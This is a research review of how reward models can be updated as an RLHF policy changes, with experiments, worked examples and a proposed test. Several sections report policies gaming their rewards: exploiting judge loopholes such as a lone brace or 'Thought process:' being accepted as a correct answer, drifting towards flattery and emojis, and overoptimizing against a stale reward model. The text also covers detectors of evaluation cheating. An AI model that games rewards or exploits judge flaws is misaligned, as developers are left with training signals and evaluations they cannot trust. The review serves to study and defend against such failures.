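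Pooling the pairs from every round worked best. By round four, this gave the reward model 4,000 pairs instead of 1,000, so some of the benefit must come from quantity. But a reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 pairs also did much better than the first-round model, which had the same number. The gold score turned negative with the first-round model once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200, but stayed positive with all the reward models from round four. So labels on newer responses helped more than the same number of labels on the original policy's responses.

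The old pairs still had some value, since a sample of 1,000 pairs spread across all the rounds did slightly better than the newest 1,000. No run used 4,000 pairs from the original policy, so it is unclear how much of the pooled model's lead came from having more data. Pooling requires no extra labels, but it takes more computation because the reward models train on 10,000 pairs in total over four rounds instead of 4,000.

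Combining the reward models was less useful than pooling their data. With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores or weights of the models from all rounds did no better than using the newest model. With the larger ones, by round four, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling the data, but both methods require running every earlier reward model during policy training.

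Restarting from the original policy was the most robust option. Continuing from the latest policy led to overoptimization again in round two, and the policy never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the last two rounds. Starting from a blend of the earlier starting point and the latest policy gave steady improvement, but the results stayed below those of a full restart, and the worst runs didn't recover.

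Even with the best choices, the gains shrank after three rounds and some overoptimization remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared each reward model's full distribution of scores with the gold model's. The two distributions grew closer until the policy's responses resembled those in the reward model's training data, then moved apart as the policy trained further. Each round of labels extended the range in which the reward model was reliable, but the policy could still train beyond that range.

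### Why the loop may not settle

Repeatedly retraining a reward model doesn't guarantee that it will stop changing. Wolf and colleagues relate their loop to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they are later applied to. In this theory, a reward model is stable if optimizing a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's responses produces the same reward model. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to reach a stable reward model only under certain conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses, and reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet this condition.

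The length example can show both outcomes. True quality peaks at 200 words, the original policy averages 100, and the reward model is r(L) = w · L. Suppose the developers discard old data each round, and that refitting sets w to the slope of true quality at the policy's current average length, (200 − m)/1,250, where m is that average. If they restart from the original policy each time, the next average is

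100 + (200 − m) / (2β)

With β = 1, the average answer length goes from 100 words to 150, 125 and 138, and eventually settles at 133. The reward model is then stable, but the answers are still much too short. With β = 0.4, the average goes to 225, 69 and 264 words, and the swings keep growing.

If the developers instead continue from the latest policy and measure the KL penalty from there, β = 0.4 gives averages of 225, 194 and 202. Continuing works better than restarting here, the opposite of the experiment's result. But the policy in the example can always change direction, while a real overoptimized policy may write responses so similar that training has little to select from. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failed runs to this loss of variety. Their KL penalty was also almost zero, so the policy had probably overoptimized heavily before each new round began.

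### How far the small experiment carries

The advice to pool data is the most likely to hold for larger systems, since OpenAI and Meta also pooled their human labels. The advice on combining reward models is less certain, because the results already changed between 70 and 160 million parameters. The number of useful rounds could also change with a stronger KL penalty, noisier labels or more than 1,000 instructions.

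The reward models were also smaller than the policy and started each round without any prior training on preferences. A general reward model already trained on millions of comparisons might gain much less from another 1,000. The simulation supports collecting new labels as the policy changes, but it doesn't measure how much those labels would improve a good general reward model.

### Making a few labels go further

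Singhal and colleagues designed D2PO to get more use out of each new label. The policy generates pairs of responses, the reward model labels them, and the policy trains on those labels with DPO. At intervals, the researchers collect gold labels for some pairs, usually those whose two responses have the closest reward scores. These gold labels update both the reward model and the policy, but the reward model never trains on its own labels.

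In the four toy tasks, D2PO started with 1,600 gold labels and collected another 1,000 to 4,000 during training. For every new gold label, its reward model labelled 16 to 32 pairs. On Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation, D2PO reached higher rewards than a policy trained only on the gold labels. It reached its maximum sooner on Unique Nouns and had no clear advantage on Math Expressions. The updated reward model's accuracy sometimes rose during training.

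A more realistic chat experiment used 500 labels from GPT-4, which cost $60. D2PO again reached a higher reward than the alternatives, but there was no consistent improvement on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares the policy's answers with another model's.

In D2PO, all the new information about preferences comes from the gold labels. The reward model learns from these and labels many more responses, which helps only if it generalizes correctly from a few examples. Keeping the reward model separate from the policy usually helped too. When the policy trained on its own labels, it failed to converge on two of the four tasks and did poorly on a third, although it did best on Contrastive Distillation.

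*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) also alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, using fresh choices from a simulator. Training the policy directly on those choices, without a reward model, worked somewhat better than training on a fixed set of choices but wasn't competitive with the version that had a reward model.

Developers can sometimes use existing human feedback to update a reward model for a policy's new outputs. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the policy is a judge that writes critiques, and a second reward model scores them. At each training step, the researchers update the second model using the judge's current output on examples that have human feedback, then use it to score the judge's critiques of the other examples.

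### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues collect no new responses or labels. They retrain the reward model on the original comparisons but count some of them more heavily than others. The idea is to estimate the loss on the current policy's responses from pairs that the original policy wrote. For a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the weight is

w = [πᵢ(y₁ | x) · πᵢ(y₂ | x)] / [π₁(y₁ | x) · π₁(y₂ | x)]

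where π₁ is the original policy and πᵢ the current one. The probability that annotators prefer y₁ doesn't appear, because the method assumes that they would judge the same pair the same way whichever policy wrote it.

Suppose the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write the preferred response, and half as likely to write the rejected one. The loss for this comparison is then multiplied by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. With enough data, minimizing the weighted loss gives the best reward model in its model class for the current policy.

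The weights can become very large because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the two responses in a comparison total 300 tokens, and each token is 5% more likely under the current policy, the comparison's weight is 1.05³⁰⁰, or about 2.3 million. Among 1,000 comparisons, this one would carry more than 99.9% of the total weight if the others had weights near 1, so the reward model would learn almost entirely from it.

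To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to a small power, 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which turns a weight of 2.3 million into 1.015. They also replace the denominator with a mixture of 90% of the original pair probability and 10% of the current one, which limits the weight to 10 before the power is applied and 1.0023 after. A pair that has become a million times less likely still gets a weight of 0.986. The final weights are therefore too close to equal to correct much of the shift.

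The policies nevertheless improved. The researchers trained in three stages and retrained the reward model between stages. The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred the policy's response to the dataset's reference response.

| Task | Policy | Standard training | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summarization | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
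| Summarization | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summarization | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average over several seeds. The gains are large on summarization and modest on chat. In another summarization test, GPT-4.1 nano provided both the training labels and the final judgments, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The full procedure took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, instead of 549.

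Much of the improvement probably came from also resetting the reference for the KL penalty to the latest policy at the start of each stage, which let the policy move further. In a single-seed summarization test, standard training scored 59.6% and the full three-stage method scored 71.7%. Resetting the reference while keeping the original reward model scored 67.5%, about two-thirds of the full gain. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

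The remaining four points could come from the weights or from training the reward model again. Ackermann and colleagues don't report a run with a retrained but unweighted reward model that would separate the two effects. They did try raising the weights to a power of 0.03, which would turn the weight of 2.3 million into about 1.55. In that two-stage test, the policy scored 72.2%, compared with 74.4% at their usual setting and 64.4% for standard training. A much stronger correction gave no further benefit, though each result came from one run.

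Their success in continuing from the latest policy also seems to conflict with the failed restarts in the four-round simulation. The stronger KL penalty may explain the difference, since it is safer to start the next stage from a policy that hasn't yet overoptimized.

Reweighting can only change how much existing human judgments count. In the length example, the original policy would almost never write a 300-word answer, so there would be no comparisons of long answers to weight more heavily. The method also requires the probability of every training response under the model that wrote it. Developers have these probabilities if they collected the data from their own policy, but usually not if they trained a broad reward model on dozens of public datasets.

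### Aligning old and new responses

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, combine old labels with new, unlabelled responses. Their method, DIAL, adds two outputs to one language model. One is a reward score trained on the old comparisons, and the other is a critic trained to score the old responses high and the new ones low. The language model is meanwhile trained to represent the two groups so similarly that the critic can't separate them. If good responses from both groups end up with similar representations, the reward score should work for both.

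To test this during reinforcement learning, the researchers used questions that a policy should either answer or refuse. After each pass of policy training, they sampled new responses and adapted the reward model to them. Over three seeds, the policy improved faster than one trained with a frozen reward model and did better on held-out questions. This is encouraging, but every question had a clear right answer, so the test provides little evidence about matters of taste.

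DIAL gets no information about which of the new responses people prefer, so it relies on old preferences still applying once the representations match. When Wu and Choudhury machine-translated English legal questions and answers into Korean, DIAL raised accuracy from 60% to 68%, close to the 69% of a reward model trained on the labelled Korean pairs. In this test, the old preferences applied by design because translation keeps the labels the same.

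A policy can also move to responses for which the old rule is wrong. Suppose the old answers have 50, 100 or 150 words and longer ones are better, while the new answers have 250, 300 or 350 words and shorter ones are better. The language model could make the two groups look identical by ignoring 200 words of each new answer's length. The reward score would still fit the old labels, but it would rank every pair of new answers wrongly.

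Wu and Choudhury describe a similar shortcut and suggest collecting more varied new responses. They also prove that the error on new responses is at most the error on old ones plus a multiple of the distance between the two groups. This proof doesn't rule out the shortcut, because the bound depends on the distance between the responses themselves, while DIAL reduces the distance between their representations.

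### Using the policy's own signals

Two methods from 2026 start from a broad reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and update it during policy training without outside labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the vectors the policy computes internally as it processes text. A small added module extracts information from these vectors and combines it with the reward model's representation of the response. The added information gets more weight as training goes on.

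For each prompt, the method builds a training pair from the responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest, and treats the highest-scoring one as preferred. The loss also rewards a wider spread of scores within each group of responses, because the scores tend to bunch together late in training. Training updates only the added module and the scoring layer, which limits the compute needed.

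With the full method and one reinforcement-learning algorithm, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy won 34.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after adjustment for length, compared with 28.4% with a frozen reward model. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the result to 25.4%, so the policy's states seem useful. Updating only the scoring layer, with the same kind of self-made labels, gave 31.0%. On a summarization task, however, that simpler update lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, while the full method raised it to 81.6%.

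The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with a Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama one, even though no human had judged the new training pairs. Huang and colleagues found that pairs of responses with different human labels tend to have less similar hidden states, especially in the policy's later layers. The policy may therefore have learned something about quality from earlier training that the reward model can use. If so, the update can't teach the reward model a preference that neither model has already learned.

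*The Flip Side of RLHF* uses the policy's average performance instead of its hidden states. Its method, SAVE, adds an output to the reward model that predicts the policy's average score on each prompt. SAVE treats responses that score above this prediction as positive examples and those that score below it as negative ones, then trains the reward model to score the positives higher and the negatives lower. Early in training, it leaves out responses that score close to the prediction, then gradually includes more of them.

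Suppose the predicted average is 1.2 and three responses score 2.4, 1.3 and 0.1. At first, SAVE might use only the responses scoring 2.4 and 0.1, because 1.3 is too close to the average. This avoids forcing a large score gap between two responses of similar quality, which can happen when developers always pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

SAVE started from a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that averaged 76.0 on six benchmarks. Training on responses from a Qwen2.5 policy raised the average to 76.7, and a stronger Qwen3 policy raised it to 77.3. Further training on existing preference data gave 76.4, and pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave 76.0 and 76.1. With the policies frozen, the averages were 76.4 and 76.5, so updating the policy alongside the reward model added less than a point.

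The benefit also depends on using a predicted average score for each group. Replacing it with the actual average lowered the reward model's benchmark average to about 69, so updating a good reward model on its own judgments can make it worse.

SAVE gets no new information about human preferences. If the reward model wrongly favours long answers, the longest ones become its positive examples, and training strengthens the mistake. *The Flip Side of RLHF* argues that policy training exposes the reward model's errors by producing responses that exploit them. But in SAVE the same reward model labels those responses, so finding them doesn't correct the errors. SAVE is better suited to making existing judgments more consistent than to discovering that they are wrong.

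The same researchers compared both methods on AlpacaEval 2, using a different reference model than in the earlier test. The table shows win rates adjusted for length.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B policy | Qwen3-4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15.4% | 50.0% |
| frozen reward model | 16.3% | 51.7% |
| updates using hidden states | 17.5% | 52.0% |
| updates using SAVE | 17.9% | 53.3% |
| new policy trained with SAVE's finished reward model | 20.2% | 54.2% |

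The hidden-state method gained only 0.3 to 1.1 points over a frozen reward model. Huang and colleagues had reported a gain of 3.1 points with the same Qwen2.5 policy and training algorithm, but the two tests used different reward models and evaluations. SAVE's gains were also small while the policy and reward model trained together. These experiments used policies with only 3 and 4 billion parameters, and a language model judged the answers.

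SAVE's finished reward model helped most when the researchers froze it and used it to train a new copy of the policy from the beginning. The new copy had the improved rewards from its first training step, which may account for some of its lead. But the updates evidently didn't limit the reward model to the policy it was updated alongside, and in this experiment a policy could benefit from them without further updates to the reward model.

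## Whether specialization hides new failures

An update to a reward model can correct only the errors that appear in its new data. A policy-specific reward model could therefore score the policy's usual responses accurately but miss new kinds of failure. It may have learned only from failures the policy has already produced, and refitting may make it forget how to detect older ones. If it started from the same checkpoint as the policy, it may also have the same blind spots.

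### Version 12 at Meta

The best-documented case is the failed version 12 of Meta's character chatbot. Its reward-model win rate was 70.7% on user conversations and 43.7% on internal testers' conversations. In the live test, the amount of engagement among active users fell, and the share of days on which users engaged at all barely moved (+0.05%). Version 11 had raised the amount of engagement by 18.2% and the share of days by 4.5%.

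In a chart caption, Nie and colleagues attribute the two win rates to two reward models, one trained on user traffic and the other on internal traffic. Their main text could also mean that one reward model scored both sets of conversations.

If there were two reward models, the gap between them is informative because a real improvement should raise both scores. Write the scores as

r_user = q + s + e_user
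r_internal = q + s + e_internal

where q is the true quality of a response, s is the error that both models make, and each e is an error that only one of them makes. Suppose these parts vary independently across responses along bell curves, with variances of 5 for quality, 2 for the shared error and 3 for each separate error. Selecting responses that score 1 point higher on the user model then raises quality by 0.5 points on average, the shared error by 0.2 and the user model's own error by 0.3. The internal model's score rises by only 0.7. The gap of 0.3 reveals the part of the gain that came from the user model's own error, but nothing reveals the shared 0.2.

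Under this account, version 12 should have shown a smaller gain on the internal model, but it lost most of the internal comparisons. Something that raised its score on user traffic must have lowered its score on internal traffic. Emojis are one possible cause, since their use jumped in versions 11 and 12 and began to look templated. But version 11 was one of Meta's most successful releases, so emojis can't be the whole explanation.

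If there was only one reward model, the gap means the apparent improvement depended on the kind of conversation. Either way, the internal win rate was a warning sign before release, when the 70.7% alone looked like a success.

Besides adopting the 65% limit, the team began to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and to aim for a win rate near 60%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. But the limit is based on a single failure, and the team also adjusted its annotation guidelines and data to reduce emojis, and stopped using predictions of user behaviour, such as whether someone would give a thumbs-up, as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, so rewarding a predicted thumbs-up favoured flattery and farewells. Nie and colleagues link the decision to stop using these predictions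 partly to version 12, which suggests that they may have been part of its reward.

Version 12 is therefore only partial evidence that specialization hides new failures. Its reward model was fitted to user conversations and badly overrated a policy trained against it. But Meta had no general reward model for comparison, and the same process produced seven successful releases. Matching also had a clear benefit in another live test, where training on prompts from conversations with the latest model, rather than earlier versions, raised the amount of engagement by 10.6%.

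### Failures the policy has not produced yet

The reward model influences the policy's responses, which become the reward model's next training data. This feedback loop corrects overrating much better than underrating. Responses that the reward model overrates become common, so annotators see them and can mark them down, while those it underrates become rare, so annotators get little chance to rate them higher.

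Suppose a policy uses ten writing styles equally often, all equally good, and the reward model misjudges one of them by 1 point. If the reward model overrates the style, the best policy under a KL penalty of β = 0.25 uses it 86% of the time, and about 243 of the next 1,000 random pairs of responses compare it with another style. If the reward model underrates the style, its share falls to 0.2%, and only about 4 of the next 1,000 pairs include it. Fresh labels would soon correct the overrating, but the underrating could last for many rounds.

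Fitting a reward model to the current policy is a good way to catch errors that the policy exploits, but only after the exploitation has begun, because until then the training data contain no examples of the failure.

A reward model trained alongside one agent may fail when used to train another. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using human feedback. They also froze a finished reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent's score from the reward model rose while its score in the game collapsed. Because the experiment both changed the agent and stopped updating the reward model, either change could have caused the failure. With language models, SAVE's finished reward model trained a new copy of its policy well, but that copy started from the same checkpoint as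 the original.

A policy can also change in ways that its reward model can't detect. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so it could no longer reward emoji use. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They found that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Training the reward model on more labels wouldn't have helped, because the responses it scored contained no emojis.

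Developers can look for a reward model's failures before the policy exploits them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a reward model's own scores to generate responses that the model scores incorrectly, then adds these to its training data. When they made up about 5% of the data, the reward model became more accurate on altered responses, with little loss elsewhere. The method can't generate every failure, and the paper doesn't claim general robustness.

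### Forgetting old failures

A reward model trained only on the latest responses can stop scoring earlier ones correctly. In the length example, refitting on long answers made the reward model rank short answers wrongly. If the policy later went back to short answers, the reward model would push it towards the worst of them.

Keeping the old data largely prevents forgetting, and training a policy-specific reward model doesn't require discarding it. Meta's December model still ranked the September batch well, and in the four-round simulation, pooling the data from every round worked best.

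General reward models can lose accuracy in the same way when developers repair them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 response pairs that other reward models disagreed on. Its average on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8 to 59.9, but its safety score fell from 78.0 to 76.4, and its score on Focus, another category, fell from 64.2 to 58.8. A fixed test set can show whether a repaired model still recognizes old failures, though it can't contain failures that nobody has seen.

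### When the judge and the policy are related

A reward model and a policy from the same checkpoint were trained on the same text, so they may share factual errors as well as preferences. Most of the evidence on this comes from judges that compare finished models.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare responses from all four. Each judge was a different model from the one that wrote its family's responses. For each family, the researchers compared the share of comparisons its responses won under its own judge with the share they won under the other three, counting ties as half a win. Simply counting how often a judge picked its own family would have been misleading, because Qwen's responses were the strongest and the other judges often picked them too.

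| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |

The average advantage was 6.7 points, and it remained when the researchers controlled for human judgments of quality. Text from related models was also more predictable to the judges, which gave each token about twice the probability on average. Controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although this correlation doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference. The judges were also unreliable in other ways, as swapping the order of two responses changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

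Judges seem to favour models that are more closely related to them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favoured models trained on text from the judge or a related model. The bias score was 23.6% when the judge had written the training text, 8.9% when another model in the same series had, and 2.8% when a model from a different series in the same family had. Among judges that handle images as well as text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour its successors, which inherited much of its training pipeline. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in only some judges: GPT and Claude gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral did not.

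These biases can distort a comparison between two models, but they don't necessarily distort training. During reinforcement learning, all the responses to a prompt come from the same policy. If the judge raises all their scores equally because the policy is a related model, the differences between the scores stay the same and the bonus doesn't affect what the policy learns. The bias becomes harmful when some responses are more familiar to the judge than others, because training can then favour familiar wording over better answers.

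It is also harmful if the judge accepts mistakes that it would make itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this by measuring how often two models give the same answer, compared with what their accuracy would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 65.3% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42.

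The researchers then had nine judges mark other models' written answers as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A policy trained against a similar judge might learn to repeat mistakes that the judge accepts, but this experiment did not train any policies.

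### Judges from another family

Using a judge from another model family should help if the two families make different mistakes. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) rewarded each token of the policy's response with the log-probability that a separate verifier model gave it. The method needs no preference labels because it assumes that a capable verifier will assign higher probability to good answers than to bad ones.

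Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on general instructions with eight different verifiers, and two commercial models then compared the results. The table shows three of the eight verifiers.

| Verifier | Win rate against the untrained policy | Win rate against Qwen's own instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| random weights | 55.8% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same model as the policy | 63.0% | 25.2% |
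| Gemma 4 E4B | 70.0% | 34.0% |

The Gemma verifier did best, but it was also several times larger than the Qwen one. The smallest Gemma verifier, with 270 million parameters, did worse than most of the other trained verifiers. Using a larger Qwen verifier didn't improve results further, which is some evidence that model family matters. A fair test would compare verifiers of equal ability from different families.

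This reward also depends entirely on familiarity, which may explain much of the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured. A policy could raise its score by writing more like Gemma, even if its answers did not improve. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge this risk and saw no sign of it, but they tested only small policies and did no long training runs.

In the experiments with Tulu policies, however, reward models that started from a different checkpoint produced worse policies. Those experiments measured general ability and didn't test for new kinds of failure. Developers may be able to get the benefits of both approaches by training with a reward model from the policy's lineage and checking samples with a judge from another family. As long as the judge's verdicts don't feed into the reward, training doesn't directly push the policy to fool it. Meta's comparison of two win rates was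 similar, but its preference models all started from Llama 3.1 70B and so could have shared errors.

Choosing a judge from a different model family may help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. In a separate experiment, they trained larger models on labels from smaller ones. The larger models gained more on tasks where the two made different mistakes, although the correlation between similarity and gain weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 after they controlled for differences in accuracy. The larger models learned directly from the labels, not by reinforcement learning, so the result only suggests that a dissimilar judge might train a better policy.

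### Blind spots in general judges

General reward models also have blind spots, and one way to find them is to look for cases where the models disagree. Luo and colleagues scored responses to 1,000 prompts with ten public reward models. For each pairing of reward models, they selected the ten pairs of responses on which the two models disagreed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which response was better in each of these 450 cases.

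Claude agreed with the most successful reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, in 91.6% of its disputes, but with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a former leader on RewardBench 2, in only 24.9%. These percentages cover only pairs that two models ranked differently. One model must be right and the other wrong on each such pair, so unlike ordinary accuracies, the percentages have to average about 50% however good the models are (the actual average was 49.9%). A reward model that loses most of its disputes may still rank most ordinary pairs correctly.

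Three researchers checked 200 of the disputed pairs, and their majority verdict matched Claude's 94.5% of the time. Some disputes were about taste, though. In one, both responses correctly explained that lemmings don't follow each other off cliffs, and Claude preferred the more detailed one. The method still finds likely errors efficiently, since it needed 450 verdicts, while labelling every pair of responses would have taken 10,000.

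Every policy trained against a general judge can exploit that judge's errors. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. Some judges accepted a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the brace on 84.7% of the problems.

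A policy can exploit such a flaw only if it happens to write the response in question. The researchers therefore calculated each pattern's exposure, the number of rewards it can expect to earn per training step:

exposure = N · p · a

A pattern earns Npa rewards per step on average, where N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of them that show the pattern, and a is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step.

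Without fine-tuning on examples of the 14 patterns, their 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced one in only 19 of 174,760 responses and exploited none within 300 training steps. The researchers then fine-tuned it on varying amounts of examples and trained it against seven judges. The policy came to exploit at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first one it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. In only 6 of those 12 runs was the first also the pattern that the judge accepted most often. Two policies trained against the same judge can therefore exploit different flaws, or one of them may exploit none. But the more policies there are, the more likely it is that at least one will find a given flaw. If each of 20 policies independently has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 88%.

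The clearest example of specialization hiding a failure comes from two judges in this study. One was a fine-tuned version of the other and was more accurate in ordinary tests (97.9% versus 93.3%). But it accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. However, the fine-tuned judge's developers had specialized it for a task, not for a particular policy. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) had already reported that model-based verifiers with high static accuracy can be easier to exploit. It recommends verifiers that classify answers over those that generate text. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, one such classifier accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems.

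Repairing one flaw at a time may not be enough for either kind of reward model. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploitation pattern that had previously taken hold first, but another took its place, only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where correct answers are rare, so each wrongly accepted response has a greater effect on training. Developers who test a judge only on problems the policy usually solves could miss this exploitation.

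General models can recognize many kinds of cheating without special training. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on about 5,000 examples of honest work and of attempts to game an evaluation. The best model gave a random example of cheating a higher suspicion score than a random honest one 96.2% of the time. However, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on two collections of long tool-use transcripts than on the other collections. The researchers also trained a detector on five of the six collections and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each collection in turn. Training improved detection on the left-out collection in five of the six cases. This is encouraging, but the collections overlap in the types of cheating they contain, so a new collection isn't necessarily a new type of failure.

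### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have introduced a new kind of failure and compared how policy-specific and general reward models handle it. A good test would use four reward models of the same size, trained on the same prompts with the same number of labels:

| Reward model | Source of training responses | Starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | the policy | the policy's own |
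| B | the policy | another family's |
| C | many different models | the policy's own |
| D | many different models | another family's |

The researchers would choose a dozen kinds of fault, such as inventing a citation or claiming to have run code without running it. They would include examples of six faults in every reward model's training data and remove all examples of the other six. They would then fine-tune copies of the policy so that each shows one of the missing faults in about 2% of its responses, and train a copy against each reward model. People who know which fault to look for would check how common it becomes.

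Afterwards, every reward model would get the same few hundred labels on the new responses. The researchers could then see which one recovers fastest and whether it still detects the six original faults.

If specialization hides new failures, A and B should match C and D on the familiar faults but do worse on the missing ones. If shared lineage is the problem, A and C should do worse than B and D. If a reward model forgets, it should lose accuracy on the original faults after its update.

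With six missing faults and three repeats, the test requires 72 policy-training runs. The main runs by Lyu and colleagues averaged 4.8 hours on one GPU, so 72 runs with a policy and judges of similar size would take about 350 GPU-hours. Using several kinds of fault matters more than collecting many examples of each, because a thousand invented citations would show only how the reward models handle invented citations.
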